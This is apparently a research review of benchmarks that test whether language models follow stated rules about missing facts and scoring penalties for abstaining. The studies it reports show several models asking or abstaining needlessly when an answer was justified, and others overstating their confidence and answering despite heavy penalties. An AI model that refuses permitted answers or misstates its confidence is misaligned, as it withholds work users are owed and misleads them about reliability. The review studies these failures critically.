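Three extensions of the benchmark test the same distinctions in settings closer to the work of an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The table gives each extension's main error rates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Ask/Act: asks when it should deny (%) | SourceScope: loss (%) | SourceScope: leakage (%) | ClosureShift: retention failure (%) |
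|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 3.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.38 | 28.62 | 0.00 | 33.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.76 | 14.47 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.07 | 4.72 | 29.70 | 18.00 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 39.00 | 77.04 | 8.48 | 78.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.60 | 71.07 | 2.73 | 97.33 |

**Ask/Act** uses all 960 prompts and attaches a decision to each truth value. The model should approve the request if the statement is true, deny it if the statement is false, and ask for more information if it is unknown. In the Service F example, it should ask under the OWA, ideally about the missing approval, and deny under the other two rules. The error rate in the table covers cases where a missing fact counts as false, so the record already justifies a denial. Five of the six models still asked for more information in more than a fifth of these cases.

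Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that errors in judging truth lead to errors in choosing actions. This is broadly right, but the change of format also affected the results. Mistral Medium made 127 errors of all kinds over three runs of the original test, but about 200 unnecessary requests for information in Ask/Act. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better in Ask/Act, choosing the right action under all three rules in 77.43 per cent of core scenarios, compared with 68.75 per cent when it only had to give a truth value. How often a model wrongly answers "unknown" doesn't reliably predict how often it will make unnecessary requests.

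**SourceScope** has 360 prompts and divides the evidence between source A, which is complete for certain kinds of fact, and source B, which is always partial. For example, if source A were a complete register of approvals and source B an engineer's notes, an approval missing from the register would not have been given, but one missing from the notes might have been. The model has to give the truth value, choose the source that settles the matter and state how it treated the missing fact. "Loss" is failing to treat a missing fact as false when the source is complete, and "leakage" is treating it as false when the source is partial.

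Models often gave the correct truth value but got another part of the answer wrong. Mistral Medium gave the right truth value 91.58 per cent of the time but got all three parts right only 79.26 per cent of the time. Results varied more between runs than in the original test. Mistral Small's rate of loss, for example, had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points over the three runs, so small differences between models mean little here.

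DeepSeek V4 Flash's result is the most surprising. In the original test, all its errors under the LCWA came from failing to treat complete kinds of fact as closed (loss), and it never treated an open kind as closed (leakage). In SourceScope, it rarely made the first error but made the second in nearly 30 per cent of the relevant cases. Describing Flash as too ready to answer "unknown" would therefore fit only the original test. The difference matters in practice because a model with high loss wastes time by treating settled questions as open, while one with high leakage may refuse a request because it looked in the wrong file.

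**ClosureShift** changes the list of complete kinds of fact during a conversation. It consists of 100 three-turn dialogues, and the facts never change. At the first turn, no kind of fact is listed as complete, so the correct answer is "unknown". At the second turn, every kind is listed, so the correct answer becomes "false". At the third turn, the list shrinks. The answer should stay "false" in the half of the dialogues where the list still includes the relevant kind of fact, and return to "unknown" in the other half.

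When the answer had to change, all six models changed it correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. But when the answer had to stay "false" at the third turn, several went back to "unknown", which Belardinelli and colleagues call a retention failure. Llama 4 Scout did this in 97.33 per cent of cases, Mistral Small in 78.67 per cent and Mistral Medium in 33.33 per cent.

The retention failures cast doubt on the near-perfect scores for changing the answer. A model that answered "unknown", "false", "unknown" in every dialogue, switching at each new list without checking what was on it, would make every required change correctly, fail every time the answer should stay the same, and get exactly half of the dialogues completely right. Scout's results are almost identical, with 99.33 per cent of changes correct, 2 per cent of unchanged answers correct and 50 per cent of whole dialogues correct.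 Without the dialogues in which the answer should stay the same, Scout would have looked like one of the best models in the test, even though it got about a fifth of the separate OWA and CWA prompts wrong.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better, with 4 per cent retention failures. In the original test, it got 38 per cent of the comparable LCWA items wrong. It may have done better here because the conversation already contained its "false" answer from the second turn, so it only had to keep that answer, not work it out again. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from others, such as the clearer contrast between successive lists.

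### How far the results reach

A script wrote all the scenarios from templates, so the correct answers are easy to verify but the English varies little. Belardinelli and colleagues did not reword the prompts, and in the extensions the models only describe actions, without searching a real database or using any other tool. The researchers present the results as a measure of whether models stick to a stated rule about missing facts, not of how well models reason in general.

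The templates may also offer a shortcut. In the released items, the LCWA prompts seem to declare approvals, clearances and permissions complete and leave notes, exceptions and reviews open. A model could then get many LCWA items right by guessing from the kind of fact, since a missing approval usually means "no" in ordinary office life. The middle three models evidently didn't benefit much from this shortcut, as they often answered "unknown" about missing approvals and permissions, but it matters more for interpreting a high score such as Maverick's. Scenarios with complete notes and incomplete approvals would test whether a model is using the list.

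The sample is also narrow, with six models from three developers and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results are not a reliable guide to how those companies' models would do, because even two versions of Llama 4 came first and last. Future scores may be harder to interpret because the questions and answers are now public and could end up in training data.

### Other tests that change the assumption

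*How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025) uses "open world" and "closed world" to describe where a model gets its facts, rather than how it should treat missing ones. The paper tests whether models can tell if a drug would still work after a change to one step in its effect on the body. In the closed-world setting, the prompt contains the relevant biology, and in the open-world setting, the model has to recall it. Models did worse in the open-world setting, but that result is about memory, since neither setting changes what a missing fact means.

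*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) is much closer to *ClosureBench*. It also keeps the question and facts the same and changes how much the record covers, but it describes the coverage in ordinary language, so the model has to work out what the record includes. Some items have a "scope mismatch" between the coverage and the question. For example, a timetable might be complete for weekdays when the question is about a Sunday train. A model that answers "no" whenever it sees the word "complete" would get this wrong.

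The paper argues that earlier research mostly treated a lack of evidence as a reason to abstain, hedge or ask for clarification, and did not test when it justifies a negative answer. If developers trained models with the same emphasis, that could help explain why so many of the errors in *ClosureBench* come from models answering "unknown" when the answer should be "false". This is a conjecture, since neither study examined how the models were trained.

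*Not What You Meant* (2026) changes the rule for a harder logical problem, in which statements depend on each other being false. Suppose the 10:15 train runs if the 10:30 doesn't, the 10:30 runs if the 10:15 doesn't, and the station café opens if either train runs. There are two consistent possibilities, and one train runs in each. Under one established convention, a statement is true if it holds in every consistent possibility, so "the café opens" is true. Under another, the well-founded semantics, the circular dependence leaves it undefined whether either train runs, so whether the café opens is undefined too. Logicians have good reasons for using either convention, so the tester has to state which one applies.

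When the prompt didn't specify a convention, the two frontier models in the study followed the same default rule. They gave a definite answer if it was the same in every consistent possibility, and otherwise answered that it could not be determined. They agreed on all 120 items. The openly available models in the study were much weaker and had no consistent default, so a tester has to establish the default rule for each model instead of assuming one.

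OpenAI's o4-mini scored 94.8 per cent in the same study, and most of its errors came under the well-founded semantics. It correctly identified the circular statements as undefined, but then treated them as false when drawing conclusions from them. In the example, this would mean finding that neither train has a definite status but still concluding that the café stays shut. Mistral Medium's main error in *ClosureBench* was the reverse, leaving a statement "unknown" when the rule made it false.

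## Do models hold back answers when told that errors cost more?

A model can apply the closed-world assumption using only the prompt. A rule that penalises errors is harder to apply because the model also has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses λ points. If c is the model's confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

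c − λ(1 − c).

Abstaining always scores zero, so a model that maximises its expected score answers only when this quantity is at least zero, which rearranges to

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. If a model's confidence is 0.7, its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. With no penalty, the threshold is zero.

The tester can produce the same threshold by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0, answering has the higher expected score when c is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the model in the example averages 0.7 by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into the first one, with λ = t/(1 − t). The 0.05 lost by answering then becomes 0.2, as in the first scheme.

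In the table, an imaginary model is asked 100 questions. Its confidence is 0.95 on 40 of them, 0.7 on 30 and 0.3 on the other 30, and these estimates are accurate.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Questions it should decline | Expected total if it follows the rule | Expected total if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 30 | 48 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 60 | 32 | −28 |
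| 9 | 0.90 | 60 | 20 | −220 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 0 | −3,132 |

The model should decline the same 60 questions at penalties of 3 and 9, because its confidence is never between 0.75 and 0.9. Whether a question is a core item therefore depends on the model as well as the rules, and the tester can't identify the core items in advance. An unchanged abstention rate is also harder to interpret than an unchanged "unknown" in *ClosureBench*. The model may have ignored the penalty, or it may have followed the rule but wrongly assigned nearly 100% confidence to every answer.

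### The proposal to state the scoring rule

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and develops the earlier version's proposal to put the threshold into the prompt. It calls a question that comes with its scoring rule an "open rubric". It argues that the right penalty depends on the situation. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. If the tester applies a penalty without stating it, the model's score depends partly on whether its answers happen to fit the tester's priorities. If the prompt states the penalty, the tester can see whether the model adjusts to it.

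A test in February 2026 gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The prompts offered credit for abstaining and set thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table gives the average score per question for the two lowest penalties.

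| Model | No rule stated, marked with no penalty | No rule stated, marked with a penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The first two columns show two scores for the same answers, so the difference between them is the share of questions the model got wrong. GPT-5 got 49 per cent right and 44 per cent wrong, and declined about 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third. Stating the penalty raised all four scores, most of all for GPT-5 and Grok 4, which had rarely abstained without it. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded to an instruction to guess, getting 46 per cent right instead of 37.

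At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were correct at the first threshold, where the penalty is 3, and fewer than 90 per cent at the second, where it is 9. The models held back more answers but still gave too many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a model that judged its chances accurately could also score below zero if it applied too low a threshold.

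The largest response in the paper comes from a side experiment with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. With no rule stated, it declined 63.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, got 16.0 per cent right and got 20.8 per cent wrong. Telling it that errors carried no penalty and that it should guess almost completely overrode this default of abstaining. It then declined only 1.5 per cent, and its share of correct answers rose to 21.8 per cent. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by fewer than 6, so it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer.

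Kalai and colleagues mainly aimed to show how scoring affects developers' choices. They tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no rule stated, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would have left it out. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The researchers acknowledge that unstated rules are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a model how confident it should be before answering.

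### Two studies in which abstention hardly moved

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models' abstention rates stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, and that the models continued to answer almost every question. Their test, RiskEval, used penalties of up to 100 with ten models on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from dozens of academic fields). In one version of the prompt, the model also stated its confidence.

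If a model gets nearly every GSM8K problem right, it isn't much of a failure for its abstention rate to stay flat as the penalty for errors rises. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models were wrong far too often for high accuracy to justify flat abstention, and their scores fell well below zero at high penalties.

The models' stated confidence lets the researchers check whether their decisions fit their own estimates. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which a model's choice matches the rule of answering when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ) and abstaining otherwise, where c is its stated confidence and λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The table gives the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is about 0.91 or higher.

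| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.935 | 0.492 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.875 | 0.373 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 0.761 | 0.119 |

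GPT-5-mini's choices matched the rule on only about a quarter of the questions. On most of the others, it answered when the rule required it to abstain, given the confidence it had stated.

Higher policy consistency isn't necessarily better behaviour, though. A model that always answers agrees with the rule whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold, so it can raise its policy consistency by stating near-certain confidence every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in the table, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 73 percentage points. It probably ranked first because it overstated its confidence, not because it responded more to the penalty.

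The same reasoning explains what Wang and colleagues describe as a shift into unstable behaviour. Policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and dropped abruptly from 10 upwards. Penalties of 5 and 10 correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.83 and 0.91, and many of the models' average stated confidences lie around or between those values. A model that answered every question would show the same drop without changing its behaviour, because the threshold had risen above its usual confidence.

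Stated confidence also stayed flat as the penalty rose, as it should, since a heavier penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct. The models therefore had a usable signal that many answers were risky, but they didn't use it. Instructing them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The models were also overconfident. Even if every decision had followed their stated confidence exactly, all ten would still have averaged below zero, although by less.

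*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) had reported a similar result in November 2025. It tested 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with no penalty for wrong answers and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The prompts stated the penalty, allowed the models to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. A model that answers everything and gets 10 per cent wrong scores 0.8 per question at a penalty of 1, −1.6 at a penalty of 25 and −9.1 at a penalty of 100.

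Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better, and that accuracy sometimes fell as the penalty rose. They blame a common form of training that, like most benchmarks, gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. They conclude that prompts can't override the resulting tendency. The explanation is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong as a general claim, since a one-line instruction moved GPT-5-mini's abstention rate by more than 60 percentage points on SimpleQA.

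### Studies that found a partial response

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) stated the confidence threshold directly instead of using penalties. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and told each model to choose an option only if it was more than T per cent confident. Otherwise, it was to reply "5", which the prompt described as asking a more knowledgeable model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion.

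GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate. But it abstained far too often at low thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that in this experiment GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent. Every question had a correct answer among its four options, so the most likely option must have a probability of at least 25 per cent. A model that estimated its confidence accurately and followed the rule would therefore never abstain at a threshold of 10 or 20 per cent.

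To describe the pattern, Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in a separate run with no option to abstain, then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from confidence and the stated threshold. Leaving aside a small adjustment for how hard the question is, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in per cent. For a model that followed the rule, T₅₀ would simply equal its confidence. At a confidence of 80 per cent, GPT-4o's T₅₀ was only about 46, and at 60 per cent it was about 10, which helps explain all the unnecessary abstentions at a threshold of 10.

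The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. For a question on which GPT-4o was 80 per cent confident, the fitted curve predicts that it would abstain about 24 per cent of the time at a threshold of 10, 53 per cent at 50 and 80 per cent at 90. The rule requires it to always answer at the first two thresholds and always abstain at the third. So higher thresholds made GPT-4o generally more cautious, but they did not work as strict cut-offs.

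Another part of the study suggests that models use an internal estimate of confidence when deciding whether to abstain. The researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity while it processed a question, pushing it towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence. Abstention ranged from 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. This shows that abstention depends on confidence, but because the prompt stated no numerical threshold, it doesn't show that the model compares its confidence with a number it has been given.

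Moon summarises two further studies in which models responded to the instructed rule but did not fully follow it. In the first, from 2025, Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Reasoning or Reciting?*) stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. According to Moon, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew but did not make the choices that would maximise their reward. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

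The second is *I-CALM* (Zong and colleagues, 2026), which found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A score-maximiser would treat the two as interchangeable. If abstaining earns r and an error costs λ, answering pays when

c ≥ (r + λ) / (1 + λ),

so a reward of 0.5 with no penalty and a penalty of 1 with no reward both give a threshold of 0.5. A model that responds to one and not the other is reacting to how the prompt describes the stakes. Moon's reading of the results is that it matters more whether the prompt rewards abstention at all than how large the reward is.

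### Why the results differ

The four studies with the most detailed results differ in several respects at once.

| Study | Models | Questions | What the prompt stated | Abstention as the stakes rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | 4 | SimpleQA | threshold and credit for abstaining | rose, but not enough |
| Kumaran and colleagues | 4 | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | threshold | rose, but GPT-4o started far too high |
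| Wang and colleagues | 10 | GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | penalty | almost flat |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 | GSM8K, GPQA, MedQA | penalty | near zero throughout |

The choice of questions may explain the difference, because both studies that found a response used SimpleQA and the other two did not. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as who won a particular award in 2010, and a model may be able to tell quickly that it doesn't know. With a hard science problem, a model can work its way to an answer whether or not its reasoning is sound. GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation. It declined most SimpleQA questions without being told to be careful, yet it was among the models that answered nearly everything on Humanity's Last Exam despite heavy penalties. The multiple-choice format is a less likely cause, since GPT-4o abstained readily on multiple-choice questions.

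The wording may matter as much. A model told only the penalty has to work out the threshold, while the prompts in the first two studies supply it. The calculation is easy for any of these models, but they may not do it. Wu and colleagues found an improvement when they split the task into steps, which supports this explanation. The difference between rewards and penalties is probably less important for the strongest models. Kalai and colleagues described the rule as a penalty in a small side test and got similar results, but they had worked out the thresholds for the model.

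Small changes in a prompt's wording can decide whether a study finds that a model responds to the rule. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80 per cent of the time at a threshold of 100. They then ran the main experiment with a paraphrase that produced 100 per cent abstention at that threshold. If they had stopped at the first prompt, Gemma would have appeared to ignore the rule. But choosing the most effective of 20 prompts shows what a model can do under favourable conditions rather than what a typical user would get. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4 per cent of the time when allowed to, which makes the remaining models look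 more responsive as a group.

Differences between models also play some part. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA. Like the frontier models, they scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but none of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. The developer alone doesn't explain the conflicting results, because DeepSeek and Qwen models appear on both sides. Separating the causes would require testing the same models on both sets of questions with both kinds of wording.

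### How people respond to penalties

Kalai and colleagues compare a model that adjusts to the stated rule to a student who guesses more or less freely depending on how an exam is marked. But exams usually set much lower penalties than these studies do. Under formula scoring, the traditional method, a wrong answer to a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) of a mark. With four options, the penalty is a third of a mark and the threshold for answering is 25 per cent, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. A candidate who can rule out one option gains a ninth of a mark on average by guessing among the other three.

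In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), the psychologists David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel pointed out that a candidate who wants the highest expected score therefore never has a reason to leave a question blank, even though the instructions in such exams typically discourage guessing. They also argued that good instructions are very hard to write for candidates who misjudge their own knowledge or have other aims, and they preferred to count correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones.

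GPT-4o's abstentions at a threshold of 10 per cent resemble those of a cautious candidate who leaves questions blank when guessing would improve the expected score. The models that kept answering at a penalty of 100 made the opposite mistake. That mistake has no parallel in formula scoring, where candidates never need to be 90 or 99 per cent sure before answering.

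## Does a high abstention rate show that a model applies the stated threshold?

GPT-4o abstained often at a threshold of 10 per cent, which suggests that a model can abstain often without applying the threshold. A prompt that states a threshold also tells the model that it may abstain, and that permission alone could raise abstention, whatever the number. To measure the number's effect, a tester has to vary it separately from the permission to abstain.

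Moon did this in November 2026, mainly with small open models. He calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers when its probability of being correct is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so he defines three requirements for following the rule and checks each one.

| Requirement | What a model does if it fails | Check |
|---|---|---|
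| Abstention is an available reply | Answers even when very unsure | Add a line that names the reply |
| The model applies the threshold to a probability of being correct | Abstains about as often at 0.5 as at 0.9 | Raise the threshold, then try supplying the probability |
| The model has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it | Declines questions it would get right and answers ones it gets wrong | Look at which questions it declines |

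Telling a model that it may reply "I don't know" meets only the requirement that abstention be available.

### Naming the reply and changing the number

The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Moon tested three each from OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B: the version trained on example replies, the version then trained on preferences between replies, and the released version. The models aren't fully independent, since OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 had nearly the same later training.

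Each checkpoint answered 500 short, trivia-style factual questions. The basic prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording, and a second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon ran both versions with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and with no scoring rule. The table shows abstention rates in per cent for the released versions, the average of all 12 checkpoints, and five of the eight other models he tested.

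| Model | No line: no rule | No line: 0.5 | No line: 0.75 | No line: 0.9 | With line: no rule | With line: 0.5 | With line: 0.75 | With line: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
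| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 6 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 32 | 39 | 41 | 39 |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With the line in place, stating a rule raised average abstention from 54 to over 90 per cent, but thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 had about the same effect: raising the threshold from one to the other lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though the higher threshold required more caution.

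An abstention rate of 93 per cent leaves little room for a further rise, as Moon acknowledges. This limit can't explain the fall without the line, where most models answered most questions. It also doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-14B, Phi-4, Mistral and Granite. With the line, these four abstained on 38 to 66 per cent of questions, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

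The 20 per cent figure is less certain than the 91 per cent. Another language model graded the replies, and it counted some as abstentions even though they didn't say they were abstaining, such as replies that discussed the question without answering it. For Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3, nearly all the abstentions counted without the line were of this kind. Counting only replies whose first sentence declares an abstention would give an average of about 14 per cent, on a larger set of 1,000 questions. With the line, the two ways of counting disagreed on only 0.4 per cent of replies, so the effect of naming the reply doesn't depend on the grader.

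Moon had already seen this effect in a pilot. He fixed the main hypotheses before the full run, and added the one about raising the threshold with the line in place before he collected the data for it. But this timeline rests mostly on his own account. The only external timestamp shows that the plan existed before the replies were graded, not before the models produced them.

### Which wording matters?

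Moon also tried other wordings on the same questions. All but the last entry in the table state a threshold of 0.75 or an equivalent penalty.

| Prompt | Average abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20 |
| The same, with the line naming "I abstain" | 91 |
| The same, with a request to reply in a few words | 9 |
| Rule stated as a penalty for errors, with no points for "I don't know" | 24 |
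| Paraphrase telling the model to reply "I don't know" below 75 per cent | 35 |
| Paraphrase telling it to answer only if more than 75 per cent sure, and otherwise abstain | 10 |
| No threshold, only an instruction to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 55 |

The two paraphrases specify the same behaviour, but their abstention rates differ by 25 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the decisions must have changed between them. That difference is far larger than the effect of raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. An evaluator who compared a threshold of 0.5 in one wording with 0.9 in the other could find a large rise or a large fall in abstention, depending on which wording had the lower threshold.

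The simple instruction to admit ignorance produced more abstention than any version of the rule except the one with the added line. The four prompts that gave the model a phrase to use, "I abstain" or "I don't know", all produced more abstention than the three that didn't. The line naming "I abstain" also restricts the format of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the restriction. However, asking for a short reply lowered abstention, so the restriction alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

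Other researchers have found similar effects. According to Moon, *I-CALM* reported that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions, and another study found that adding an "unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions.

*Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how the presentation of the answer options affects models' answers to logic problems. "Instruction boundary" refers to whether a prompt gives too little, enough, or too much information. The correct answer was "true" or "false" for half of the problems and "unknown" for the other half. The standard prompt listed and defined all three options. Other prompts suggested one of the options or left out the definitions.

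Each cell below shows percentage accuracy on the true-or-false items before the slash and on the "unknown" items after it.

| Model | Standard prompt | Suggests "true" or "false" | Suggests "unknown" | No definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63 / 27 | 62 / 48 | 21 / 93 | 12 / 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 / 52 | 34 / 80 | 19 / 91 | 45 / 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37 / 67 | 56 / 14 | 5 / 98 | 19 / 62 |
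| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 / 86 | 60 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21 / 76 | 9 / 91 | 2 / 99 | 23 / 50 |

When the prompt suggested "unknown", all five models got at least 91 per cent of the "unknown" items right, but at most 21 per cent of the others. An evaluator who used only unanswerable questions would have concluded that the models were good at abstaining. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Gemini scored 52 per cent overall with the standard prompt and 51 per cent with the suggestion, because its gains on one half of the items roughly cancelled its losses on the other.

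Ling and colleagues also left a label out of the prompt; their example offers only "true" and "unknown". This change raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the "unknown" items from 52 to 80 per cent and lowered its accuracy on the other items from 40 to 26 per cent.

Some of the figures are doubtful. Adding one worked example with a "true" or "false" answer raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the true-or-false items from 21 to 99 per cent. One example can hardly have taught it to solve the problems, so the scoring or the balance of "true" and "false" items may have contributed. The models are also old. But Llama's accuracy of 100 per cent on one half of the items and zero on the other is what you would expect from a model that replies "unknown" to everything.

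### Removing the correct option

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) compared the effect of a penalty with that of an instruction to abstain. They removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions, leaving the model to choose one of nine wrong options or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer.

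To exclude questions that a model couldn't solve, they looked only at those it had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test. They also removed questions that still had a defensible answer after they deleted the official one. For example, one question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The official answer was 1 to 4, but the option 15 to 60 was also correct.

The table shows the percentage of these previously solved questions on which each model chose a wrong option. In the first three numeric columns, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct. In the last two, the penalty stayed at 1 and the instruction changed.

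| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Told only to maximise its expected score | Told to abstain if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 23.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
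| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 |

Changing the penalty moved these figures by at most 1.5 percentage points. Telling the models what to do when no option was correct lowered the figures by 8 to 30 points compared with giving the scoring rule alone. The instruction "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" was much less effective, and three of the six models did slightly or substantially worse with it than with the scoring rule alone. The models may not have been uncertain, because they had worked out an answer and then picked the nearest option.

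The flat response to the penalty doesn't show that these models ignore penalties, though. With 4 points for a correct answer and a penalty of L, a model should answer when its probability of being correct is at least L/(4 + L), so the three penalties correspond to thresholds of 11, 20 and 33 per cent. A model that detects that the correct option is missing should abstain at all three, while one that gives a wrong option a high probability of being correct should answer at all three. These are therefore control items for the penalty, because changing it doesn't change the correct action.

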